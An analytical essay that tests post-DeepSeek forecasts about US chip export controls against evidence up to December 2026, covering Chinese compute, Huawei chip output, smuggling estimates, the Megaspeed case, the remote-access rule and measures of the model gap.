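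Chinese companies were still far behind in total compute. ChinaTalk put the world's stock at about 20 million H100-equivalents. If American companies could use everything that China did not, they had about six times as much as China. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, gives similar ratios. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, and projects the ratio under two American policies. The loose policy lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud providers. The strict policy shuts down unlicensed renting and smuggling, and withdraws the permits for exporting the H200, a more powerful version of the H100.

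| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 7× | 5× | 3× |
| Strict | 12× | 17× | 5× |

In 2027 the choice of policy makes a large difference. By 2030, the growth of Chinese chipmaking matters about as much as policy, since a loose policy with slow Chinese growth and a strict policy with fast growth both result in a ratio of five to one. These are projections, but they agree with ChinaTalk's count for 2026, so the first part of the forecast looks correct.

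### Delays and shortages

The first sign that DeepSeek was having trouble with deployment came within weeks of R1's release, when its service suffered outages and the company temporarily stopped accepting new users. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thought a shortage of computing capacity was far more likely. Heim and Huang had predicted that DeepSeek would struggle with a surge of users.

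DeepSeek then delayed R2, its planned successor to R1. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's Ascend chips. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, which summarises the report, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run on the Ascend chips. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for running the finished model. Investing.com's *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025) reports that the launch had been due in May and slipped mainly because of the chip trouble. KrASIA's *DeepSeek delays R2 launch over chip woes* (2025) adds that the delay was also due to data labelling taking longer than planned.

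The delay is weaker evidence for the time-lag argument than it seems. The account of it relies on anonymous sources, and DeepSeek evidently had Nvidia chips to go back to. It lost the time trying to do without them, at Beijing's urging. Beijing would probably have pushed less hard if Washington had never restricted chips, so the controls may still have contributed to the delay indirectly.

The clearest complaints came in November 2026, after the United States restricted the renting of advanced chips in data centres abroad. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) report in *Jensen Huang is back* that overseas data centres had supplied about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that a future model could take longer to develop because of the loss, adding, "It sets everyone back in China." Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale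 back its long-term data centre plans. DeepSeek faced a wait of more than a year for the latest Chinese chips.

These statements are fairly credible, because executives do not like giving shareholders bad news. But the executives were predicting delays, not reporting them, and were reacting to a rule that was only days old. Beijing also caused some of the shortage. Kok and colleagues cite a Reuters report that the Chinese government had withheld approval for a shipment of about 600,000 H200s because it wanted companies to buy Chinese chips.

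There is also evidence that the controls did not broadly limit deployment. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites an official estimate that more than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by the end of June 2026. So the controls did not keep AI from ordinary users. They may have limited how much each person could do with it, which a count of users doesn't measure. A short chat takes very little compute compared with an AI agent that works on a task for hours.

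### Chinese-made chips

Brookings had predicted that China would inevitably learn to make leading-edge chips, and the backfire argument depends on this happening fairly soon. In early 2025, expectations that it would were high. In February, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping that he was less worried about the supply of advanced chips, and that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards self-sufficiency of over 70% across the chip industry by 2028. Allen advised Americans to take Ren seriously.

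Huawei designs the Ascend chips, and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes most of the newer ones. SMIC prints many chips at a time on a disc of silicon called a wafer, and its yield is the share of them that work. In early 2025 Allen's sources said that SMIC was making 20,000 wafers a month with its best mass-production process, called 7-nanometre, at a yield of about 20%, and hoped to reach 50,000 by the end of the year. Each wafer held about 80 of the chips that Huawei needed, each Ascend 910C used two, and about 75% of the assembled units worked. If SMIC had used all of its 50,000 wafers for Huawei, the output would have been:

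$$50{,}000 \times 80 \times 0.20 \div 2 \times 0.75 = 300{,}000 \text{ Ascend 910Cs a month}$$

That would be 3.6 million a year. Allen did not expect that many, because SMIC also has to make Huawei's phone chips and serve other customers, but he did think China would have "millions of chips" within a year or two.

SMIC seems to have come close on wafers. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates that it would make 45,000 a month at 7 nanometres or more advanced by the end of 2025, and 60,000 in 2026. Allen expected the yield to rise well above 20%, but the bank Goldman Sachs assumed only 23% for 2026, according to *DeepSeek为什么要16000张卡？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The same article puts the yield of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC at over 90%. Goldman also estimated that China could supply only 8% of the advanced wafers it needed in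 2025, and that it would still be a third short in 2035.

Huawei made far more chips than most people expected. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, assumed 800,000 for 2025, a deliberately generous figure that was double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei did make that many, and expected it to make 1.5 million in 2026. So Huawei has roughly reached Allen's millions of chips, but they are much weaker than Nvidia's. Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Measured in H100-equivalents, Epoch AI puts 2026 output at 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, so Huawei's is less than 4% of Nvidia's.

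Much of that output also depended on foreign parts. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted their sale in December 2024. Of the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects for 2026, only about 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, and the remaining 510,000 use stockpiled or smuggled stacks. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

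The controls have probably made Chinese companies more eager to buy Chinese chips. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models, observes in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that Chinese chips spread faster as the controls tightened, and that some were beginning to be used to train models as well as run them. But Beijing's campaign for self-reliance began before the controls of October 2022. Allen points out that by 2020 the Communist Party had already told government agencies to replace foreign technology within three years. Huawei is also limited by production rather than demand. Liang reportedly said that he would not mind paying twice as much for its chips if he could get them, and Huxiu reports that he planned to install at least 160,000, an order that could take Huawei a year to fill. As long as production is the limit, more eager buyers add few chips, and the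 American restrictions on chipmaking tools hold production down. The backfire argument could still prove correct around 2030, in Rhodium's fast-growth scenario.

### Why the models did not fall further behind

The third part of the forecast has been the least accurate. In August 2026 several experts told the German broadcaster DW that the gap between Chinese and American models was narrowing, or had closed on some tests. The same month Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rated the United States and its allies as dominant in chips and cloud computing but only level with China in AI models.

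One reason is that Chinese companies got access to Blackwells, which Ball's forecast assumed they would struggle to do. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after a large AI conference in Shanghai, found that they still trained their most advanced models largely on Blackwell-class hardware that they used through partners abroad.

Strong models may also have needed fewer chips than people expected. Heim and Huang said that the controls would significantly affect training if the next generation of models required 100,000 chips. DeepSeek had about 20,000 chips of the H100's generation, according to leaked minutes of a 2026 investor meeting. If each one ran at 40% of an H100's peak speed, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in just under five months. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶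 operations, according to Kaplan's disclosure of December 2026.

### Chips, money or people

Chinese models still lagged behind the best American ones, and the controls are only one possible reason. According to minutes of that investor meeting, quoted by Zhang in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, Liang said that every difference in talent, models and applications came down to computing power. DeepSeek had not confirmed the minutes, but they are probably not invented, since Liang later suspended a second round of fundraising partly because he was frustrated by online reports of his comments, according to Fortune (2026).

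Even if Liang was right, export controls were only part of the reason for the shortage of computing power. The minutes attribute it both to the restrictions on buying chips and to the smaller sums that China invests. Liang added that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent all of its new funding, about $7.4 billion, on compute. He had said in 2024 that money was not the problem, but by 2026 it was, and lifting the embargo would not have solved it.

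A shortage of talent looks like a weaker explanation. According to the minutes, DeepSeek is 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies while using a twentieth of their compute. Amodei guesses that costs fall fourfold a year. At that rate, a delay of that length would by itself make a model four to eight times cheaper to match. DeepSeek's twentyfold saving would then be two and a half to five times better than the trend, which would be surprising for a company short of good engineers, although training on American models' outputs could produce the same saving. In Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, an unofficial translation, Liang calls the talent shortage a passing phase. He blames some of the lag on a late start in labelling high-quality data, which he says depends mainly on time, and complains that China spreads its resources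 over too many companies.

The effects of money and of the controls are also hard to separate. Nvidia could sell every chip it could get made, so each chip the controls kept out of China went to another buyer, usually an American one. American companies paid for those chips, but without the controls they would have had fewer to buy. Before the controls, leading Chinese firms were spending nearly as much on data centres as American ones, and Allen thought it entirely possible that China would have been ahead by 2025 without the controls.

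Heim and Huang pointed out that American companies keep their best systems private for a while, so comparing public models makes China's lag look too short. But the same correction applies to China, because test results for a preview of R1 were published in November 2024, two months before R1 was released.

Anthropic claimed in 2026 that the controls had been "incredibly successful", and that Chinese companies were close to American ones only because of their talent, use of loopholes and copying of American models. This may be true, but it is too easy to defend, because its defenders could cite a large gap between the two countries' companies as proof that the controls work and a small gap as proof that the controls have loopholes.

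The rule of November 2026 offers a much better test, because it removed a large share of China's compute within days and left its money and engineers in place. An analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues expects start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most, because they own little hardware, and Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu to suffer least. If chips are the main cause of the lag, the start-ups' models should fall behind those of the three large companies during 2027. If the start-ups and the large companies fall behind by the same amount, something else is probably responsible. This could be the American crackdown on distillation, which *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists alongside the controls as a threat to Chinese companies. Researchers would therefore also need to know which companies had relied most on distillation.

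Data on chip prices and training dates would also help. If Chinese companies pay well above the American price for the same chip, supply is limiting them more than money is. If companies in both countries told government testers when they finished training each model, as well as when they released it, the testers could measure the lag without the distortion from unreleased models.

### Verdict

Heim and Huang were right that January 2025 was too early to judge the controls and that China would be short of compute. Their argument was weaker by spring 2026, because China had by then replaced or outgrown its old stock of chips and its models had still not fallen further behind. As of December 2026, no one had shown that the controls can widen the gap between American and Chinese models.

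## The claim that tighter controls could keep advanced chips out of China

Many hawks thought R1 revealed gaps in the export controls that the United States should close. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most ambitious version of this argument in an essay published the week after the release. He wrote that well-enforced controls would decide whether one country or two had AI more capable than people, and that smugglers could not move enough chips to change the outcome.

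### One AI power or two

Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things", most likely in 2026 or 2027. He thought building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. DeepSeek's savings did not change this estimate, because he had already allowed for falling costs. He was certain that several American companies would have the chips, but it was unclear whether China would get them too.

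If China did get advanced chips, Amodei argued, the world would be "bipolar", with both countries having "countries of geniuses in a datacenter", or huge numbers of AI systems producing very fast advances in science and technology. He doubted that the balance would last, because China could put more of its talent and money into military uses and, with its larger industrial base, might take a commanding lead.

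Amodei argued that if China could not get the chips, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while. Because AI systems can help to build better AI systems, the United States and its allies might turn a short lead into a lasting one. He thought Chinese-made chips would not compete with American ones any time soon, so he saw export controls as "the only thing" that could stop China from getting millions of chips. He said he wanted to prevent Chinese military dominance and had no wish to deny China the medical and scientific benefits of AI.

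The weakest step is the one from millions of chips to the AI itself. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and a million H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would complete a run of that size in about three days:

$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{6} \times 4 \times 10^{14}} = 250{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 2.9 \text{ days}$$

One such run doesn't need a million chips, but a company would need them for its experiments and for running many copies of the finished model at once. If China were short of chips, it might therefore have a smaller "country of geniuses", whereas Amodei's argument requires it to have none. His two worlds are less distinct than he made them, though the difference in size could still matter a great deal in a war or an economic contest.

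The date he gave has not yet passed. Rhodium Group wrote on 2 December 2026 that AI models could not yet build their successors without human help, but might be able to soon.

### The limit on smuggling

One objection is that China would smuggle the chips it could not buy. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips, a mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s, and the controls had never allowed Nvidia to sell H100s to China. Amodei agreed that some of the chips had probably been smuggled, but he wrote that the controls were not designed to stop a few tens of thousands of chips. He argued that $1 billion of trade can be hidden, but that hiding $10 billion is hard and hiding $100 billion is harder still, and that a million chips might also be physically difficult to smuggle.

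The $10 billion limit and the million-chip limit are different. Amodei valued DeepSeek's 50,000 chips at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, $10 billion buys 500,000 chips, and a million chips cost $20 billion. He also didn't say whether the $10 billion was per year or in total.

Amodei took DeepSeek's mixed stock of chips as a sign that the controls were working, since otherwise the company would have had only H100s. That inference is fair for 2023 and 2024, when the controls evidently made DeepSeek settle for worse chips. But its stock at that time is poor evidence of how much smugglers could move two years later, once they had established routes and buyers.

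### What the hawks asked for

Amodei wanted the government to ban the H20 and close loopholes quickly. Two Washington policy papers from the same fortnight were more specific.

RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, mostly blamed the government's slowness for gaps in the chip controls. The Commerce Department realised within a month of the October 2022 rules that chips like the H800 escaped them, but didn't act until October 2023. Reports of a plan to restrict high-bandwidth memory appeared in July 2024, but the restriction didn't follow until December, which gave Chinese companies five months to stockpile. Lin and Heim wanted the government to restrict the H20 before companies could stockpile it too. The H20 is 6.7 times slower than an H100 at calculation but runs reasoning models like R1 well. They also wanted more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security,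 and staff there who understood chip hardware.

The Foundation for American Innovation made both requests too, and suggested that the Bureau verify where chips were and set up a whistleblower programme. It also asked for controls on remote access, in which customers rent chips in data centres abroad. Amodei's essay did not discuss remote access. The foundation backed the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives had passed in 2024 but the Senate had not taken up. The bill would let the Commerce Department restrict such rentals while still licensing American cloud companies to offer them.

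Amodei's omission of compute rented abroad turned out to be serious. Chinese companies can use chips in Malaysia, for example, without smuggling them into China. In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies were renting about a million H100-equivalents abroad, more than twice what smugglers had brought in.

### What the government did

The United States changed course several times over the next 22 months.

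| Date | Step | Effect on the controls |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The government halts H20 sales to China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | The Bureau announces that it will not enforce the AI diffusion rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | The government allows H20 sales again, and soon asks for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| 30 September 2025 | The Bureau extends its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates | Tighter |
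| November 2025 | The Bureau suspends the affiliates rule for a year | Looser |
| December 2025 | President Trump agrees to license sales of the H200 for a 25% share | Looser |
| 16 November 2026 | The Bureau files a rule restricting remote access | Tighter |
| 23 November 2026 | The Bureau blacklists seven companies in Southeast Asia | Tighter |

All three of the hawks' papers had called for a ban on the H20. The US government banned it for three months, then reversed the ban after intense lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025). The decision to license H200 sales to Chinese companies went much further, because the H200 calculates at least as fast as an H100 and is therefore at least 6.7 times as fast as the H20. Beijing then held up a large shipment of H200s, and for a time did more than Washington to keep them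 out of China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security says the diffusion rule "has never been enforced". The Bureau suspended the affiliates rule less than two months after it took effect, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends that suspension to 10 January 2027.

The remote-access rule was the first large tightening that lasted more than a few months on paper, or at least the first with a chance to. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It took effect on 19 November. The full text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has two main parts:

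- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply a significant amount of compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.
- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report what they ship.

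The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a "significant" amount as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, so a data centre below the threshold would have needed much longer than two months to train it. Linked data centres that share work are counted together toward the threshold.

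### How many chips got through

The largest estimate of smuggling comes from SemiAnalysis, which tracks where AI chips go after production. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 12 November 2026) reported that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. The figure excludes chips like the H20 that Nvidia designed to comply with the export controls.

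This estimate is in gigawatts, a measure of electrical power, so comparing it with Amodei's limit takes two conversions. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* equates 1.5 gigawatts with up to 1.5 million chips, or one kilowatt each. That is probably a maximum, because each working chip also needs a share of the power for the server, network and cooling. Assuming a total of two kilowatts per chip, 1.5 gigawatts would run 750,000 chips.

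Amodei's figures work out to $20,000 a chip. More recent chips cost more. SemiAnalysis found that the servers China imports through Malaysia and Indonesia are worth $350,000 to $450,000 each on average. If those are the usual eight-chip servers, each chip costs about $50,000, including its share of the server.

| Power per chip | Number of chips | Value at $20,000 each | Value at $50,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
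| 1 kilowatt | 1.5 million | $30 billion | $75 billion |
| 2 kilowatts | 750,000 | $15 billion | $37.5 billion |

Every value in the table is above $10 billion. The number of chips is above a million only if each uses much less than two kilowatts. The top right figure is also unlikely, since the newer, more expensive chips use more power than the older ones.

ChinaTalk's estimate for April 2026 was lower, at 452,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. At $20,000 each, that is about $9 billion, with a range of $4 billion to $27 billion. ChinaTalk's central estimate is just under Amodei's dollar limit, while SemiAnalysis's is above it. The two estimates are closer than they look because SemiAnalysis counted seven months later, in a year when the trade seems to have grown quickly.

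SemiAnalysis sells its data and keeps most of its sources private, but it has published some of its evidence. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) compares the customs records of Taiwan, where most of these servers are made, with those of China. The value of servers China recorded importing from Taiwan was 75 times the value Taiwan recorded exporting to China. Taiwan records the country a server is shipped to, while China records the country where it was made. A Taiwanese server that goes to Malaysia and then on to China therefore appears in Taiwan's figures as an export to Malaysia and in China's as an import from Taiwan.

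Some of this trade is legal, since the same customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But the average value of servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia rose sharply in 2026 and overtook the average for American imports, and only AI servers are that expensive. Nanos and colleagues put the value visible in public records at $11 billion or more for 2026. Customs records don't show whether a chip was smuggled or is a licensed H200, so the true figure for smuggling through these routes could be somewhat lower. It could also be higher, because SemiAnalysis believes the largest source of smuggled chips is the United States itself, from which traders re-export them.

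If the $11 billion figure is roughly right, Amodei was correct that $10 billion of chips is hard to hide. The trade shows up in statistics the Chinese government publishes. But he wrongly assumed that somebody would stop a trade once it was visible.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, shows how visible the trade could be. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations and outside safety circles, recounts its history in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). In October 2023 the United States banned sales of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later, a newly created Singaporean company took ownership of Megaspeed, and four days after that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience running data centres,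 and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash.

The Chinese technology company Alibaba then became Megaspeed's main customer, and lenders provided billions of dollars. Suppliers could ship chips to Megaspeed without a licence because on paper it was not Chinese. Erich Grunewald, a chip-smuggling researcher from AI safety circles, reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) that the company bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers. Megaspeed had almost no money of its own, yet its purchases came to nearly half the amount that Amodei thought would be hard to hide.

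Most of that may have been legal. Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which the rules then allowed, but investigators suspect that it also sent some into China illegally. The American investigation began in 2024, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list in June. McGuire reports that Megaspeed still got chips from other Nvidia customers. One of these may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker. Companies can sell to Aivres without a licence because the controls do not cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

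According to Rhodium Group, which relies on press reports, the Commerce Department then paused its investigation after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted the Bureau, and delayed blacklisting Megaspeed for months although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted it done. The Department blacklisted Megaspeed, five related companies and a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba on 23 November 2026, after those reports appeared. Officials will presume that any application to export to these companies should be denied. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the Bureau cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not assert that any diversion had taken place.

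### Nvidia's account

Nvidia stated in early 2025 that DeepSeek's work fully complied with the export controls, and its CEO, Jensen Huang, insisted for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he did believe "computers are being smuggled with our chips". According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling. He said he had probably become aware of possible smuggling around 2025.

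In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) maintained that Nvidia had followed the law. He said he believed the company had not sold, and would not sell, restricted chips "to any customer it believed was diverting" them. He said he had not thought Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia was still investigating. He described a new Nvidia technology for detecting smuggling and two new senior compliance posts, but added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

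Huang's denial is compatible with SemiAnalysis's estimate, because he described what Nvidia believed about its own customers, and much of the trade appears to run through companies that buy from those customers. Senators asked him repeatedly how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire calls his answers evasive. The exact number of diverted chips is therefore still unknown, and the best way to find it would be to check Nvidia's sales records against what is installed in each Southeast Asian data centre.

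### What strict controls could have achieved

ChinaTalk's count allows a rough estimate of how China would have fared under the policy that the hawks wanted. Without rented and smuggled chips, China would have had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in April 2026 instead of 2.8 million. Of those, 243,000 were legal imports made after October 2023, chiefly H20s. If the United States had also banned the H20 when the H800 rule took effect, China would have been left with the chips it had made itself and its older imports:

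$$904{,}000 + 217{,}000 \approx 1.1 \text{ million}$$

That is a large cut, of about 60%. The estimate assumes perfect enforcement, and that Chinese companies could not have made more chips to fill the gap. The second assumption is plausible because production was already limiting them. The estimate also covers a period before Amodei's essay. Controls that began in early 2025 would have cut less, since China had already imported many of its H20s by then.

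China got 2.8 million chips in total, which meets Amodei's own test of millions. It is less clear whether that makes the world bipolar, because he expected several American companies to have millions each. Even under perfect enforcement, China would have had over a million. The controls could have made one side much stronger than the other, but they could hardly have left China without chips for developing AI.

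The reaction to the November rule suggests that enforcement can work fast. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Banks suspended loans for data centre projects, and operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their Nvidia chips. This happened within about two weeks, before the Bureau had punished anyone under the rule. Large companies seem to obey quickly when they think the government is serious, and a trade of this size depends on them.

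However, smugglers will adapt. Chinese companies can still buy chips in the United States, or build data centres there and use them from abroad. The exemption for recommendation systems could be hard to enforce, since the same chips can also train language models. McGuire expects Congress to pass three further measures by the end of 2026, including a ban of at least 18 months on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled policy is more likely than full enforcement, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree.

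The customs records that exposed the trade could also show whether the rule is working. If the value of Taiwanese servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia collapses during 2027, and the trade does not move through other countries instead, the hawks will have good evidence that strict controls can work. A shift to new countries within a few months would suggest that Amodei's confidence in enforcement was misplaced.

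### Whether anyone tried them

Amodei's forecast was about "well-enforced" controls, which the United States did not have from January 2025 to November 2026. It banned the H20 for three months, dropped the diffusion rule, licensed the H200 and left remote access open. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the November rule and said China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years". So the growth of smuggling and renting in those months does not refute the claim that strict controls would work.

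It does count against the claim as practical advice. Amodei thought AI surpassing people might arrive in 2026, which left almost no time for a slow start. The government's reasons for holding back, such as Nvidia's lobbying, lost revenue and the wish for better relations with Beijing, were foreseeable in January 2025, and all could return. The plan works only if Washington enforces it consistently for several years, so the three papers should have included an estimate of how likely that was, but none did.

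### Verdict

Strict controls would probably have cut China's compute by more than half, but would not have left the United States as the only country able to build very capable AI. Amodei's upper estimate for the dollar value of smuggled chips was probably too low, at least under weak enforcement. His upper estimate of a million smuggled chips may or may not have held.

The United States did not try the controls he asked for until November 2026. As of 5 December, the remote-access rule was 16 days old.

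## The claim that China had caught up

R1 tied with o1 at mathematics and contest programming in DeepSeek's own table. Many people, including Garrison Lovely's critic on LessWrong, concluded that China had caught up. Dario Amodei, who also comes from safety circles, predicted from the same results that the gap would not stay so small.

### Parity or a crossover point

Amodei agreed that R1 and o1 were similar, and attributed this to timing, because reinforcement learning for reasoning was still new and cheap. He called this a "crossover point", when several companies could make good reasoning models for a while. He expected it to end "rapidly" as companies raised their spending on this training to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. He also expected export controls to leave DeepSeek much further behind its American rivals in chips once those rivals built their next clusters.

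Amodei thought V3, the general model underneath R1, showed DeepSeek's usual lag behind American companies. He judged it close to American models seven to ten months older. Other comparisons gave similar figures. SemiAnalysis matches V3 with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven and a half months earlier, and *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker by yaroslavvb, puts V3 almost ten months behind. R1 came less than a month after V3 and was much closer to the American models of its day. If Amodei was right, the lag should then have returned to roughly seven to ten months.

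Amodei also suspected that R1 owed some of its fame to its interface. R1 was the first model to show users its reasoning, whereas o1 showed only the answer. Seeing that reasoning made R1 look more impressive next to o1 than its scores alone would have.

Both predictions are too vague to check as stated. If China had caught up, the lag should have fallen to near zero and stayed there on a broad set of tests, including some that the Chinese developers did not choose. If January 2025 was a crossover point, the lag should have been clearly longer by the end of 2026, and fewer companies should have been making good reasoning models.

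### How to count the months

An analyst measures a Chinese model's lag by finding how much earlier an American model first reached the same ability. This requires a single scale of ability, which is hard to build because companies test their models on different benchmarks of varying difficulty.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

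$$\text{expected score} = \sigma\big(s \times (C - D)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known results, so two models can share a scale even if they have taken few of the same tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets GPT-5 at 150.

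Even with a good scale, there are several ways to count how far a Chinese model lags. New models arrive every few weeks or months and rarely score exactly the same as an earlier one, so the analyst has to choose whether to compare the Chinese model with the American model just above it or the one just below. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), reports both results as the ends of a range.

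These counts measure how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. A forward-looking count would estimate how long China will take to match today's best American model, which is usually the more interesting question but requires a forecast.

### One table, several answers

Epoch AI published a table of ECI scores at the end of 2025 that shows how much these choices matter. R1 scored 139.33. Until December 2024, the best American model was o1-mini, a small version of o1, which scored 136.44. OpenAI released the full o1, which scored 142.28, on 5 December. It was the first American model to score at least as high as R1, which came out 46 days later.

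Six months later, on 25 July 2025, Alibaba released Qwen3-Thinking, which scores 145.26. The first American model at that level was OpenAI's o3, at 146.76. OpenAI announced o3 with impressive test results on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025. Qwen3-Thinking was therefore 100 days behind o3's release and 217 days behind its announcement.

To compare o1 fairly with both Chinese models, we should treat it the same way. OpenAI first showed o1, as a preview, on 12 September 2024, 130 days before DeepSeek released R1.

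| Where the count starts | R1 | Qwen3-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the first American model to match it | 46 days (o1) | 100 days (o3) |
| First showing of that model | 130 days (o1) | 217 days (o3) |
| Release of the last American leader it beat | 130 days (o1-mini) | 122 days (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

The lag grew a lot in the half year after R1 in the first two rows and shrank slightly in the third, and an analyst could honestly report any of these results.

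The release date is better for measuring what the public could use, and the announcement date for measuring what each country's companies could build. However, Epoch AI's score for o3 is for the April version, and the December version that was announced may have been different. The scores are also uncertain, and R1's plausible range of 136.87 to 141.20 overlaps with the ranges for both o1-mini and o1.

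Comparing scores from different editions of the index adds another error, because Epoch AI recalculates every score as new results come in. DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 144.60 in the 2025 table and 146.46 in a May 2026 table, although the model had not changed.

The lag grows daily between releases, so Epoch AI calculates it for each day and takes the average. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models were seven months behind on average. The longest lag was 14 months, because no Chinese model surpassed GPT-4 until May 2024. The shortest was four months, which fits the 130-day count for R1.

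### The second half of 2025

The best evidence for Amodei's forecast comes from the months after Qwen3-Thinking. On the ECI, Chinese models hardly improved between July and December 2025:

| Chinese model | Release | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | July 2025 | 145.26 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 145.28 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 145.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 144.60 |

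Over the same months the best American score rose from 147.42 to 153.99. At the end of the year no Chinese model had surpassed o3, so the lag, counted from o3's release, had reached eight and a half months. That is within the range Amodei had given for V3, so his forecast of the lag would have looked right on 31 December 2025.

He was already wrong about the number of companies. By then Alibaba, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek had all released reasoning models that scored higher than R1 or o1. Reasoning training may have become more expensive, but several Chinese companies still did it well.

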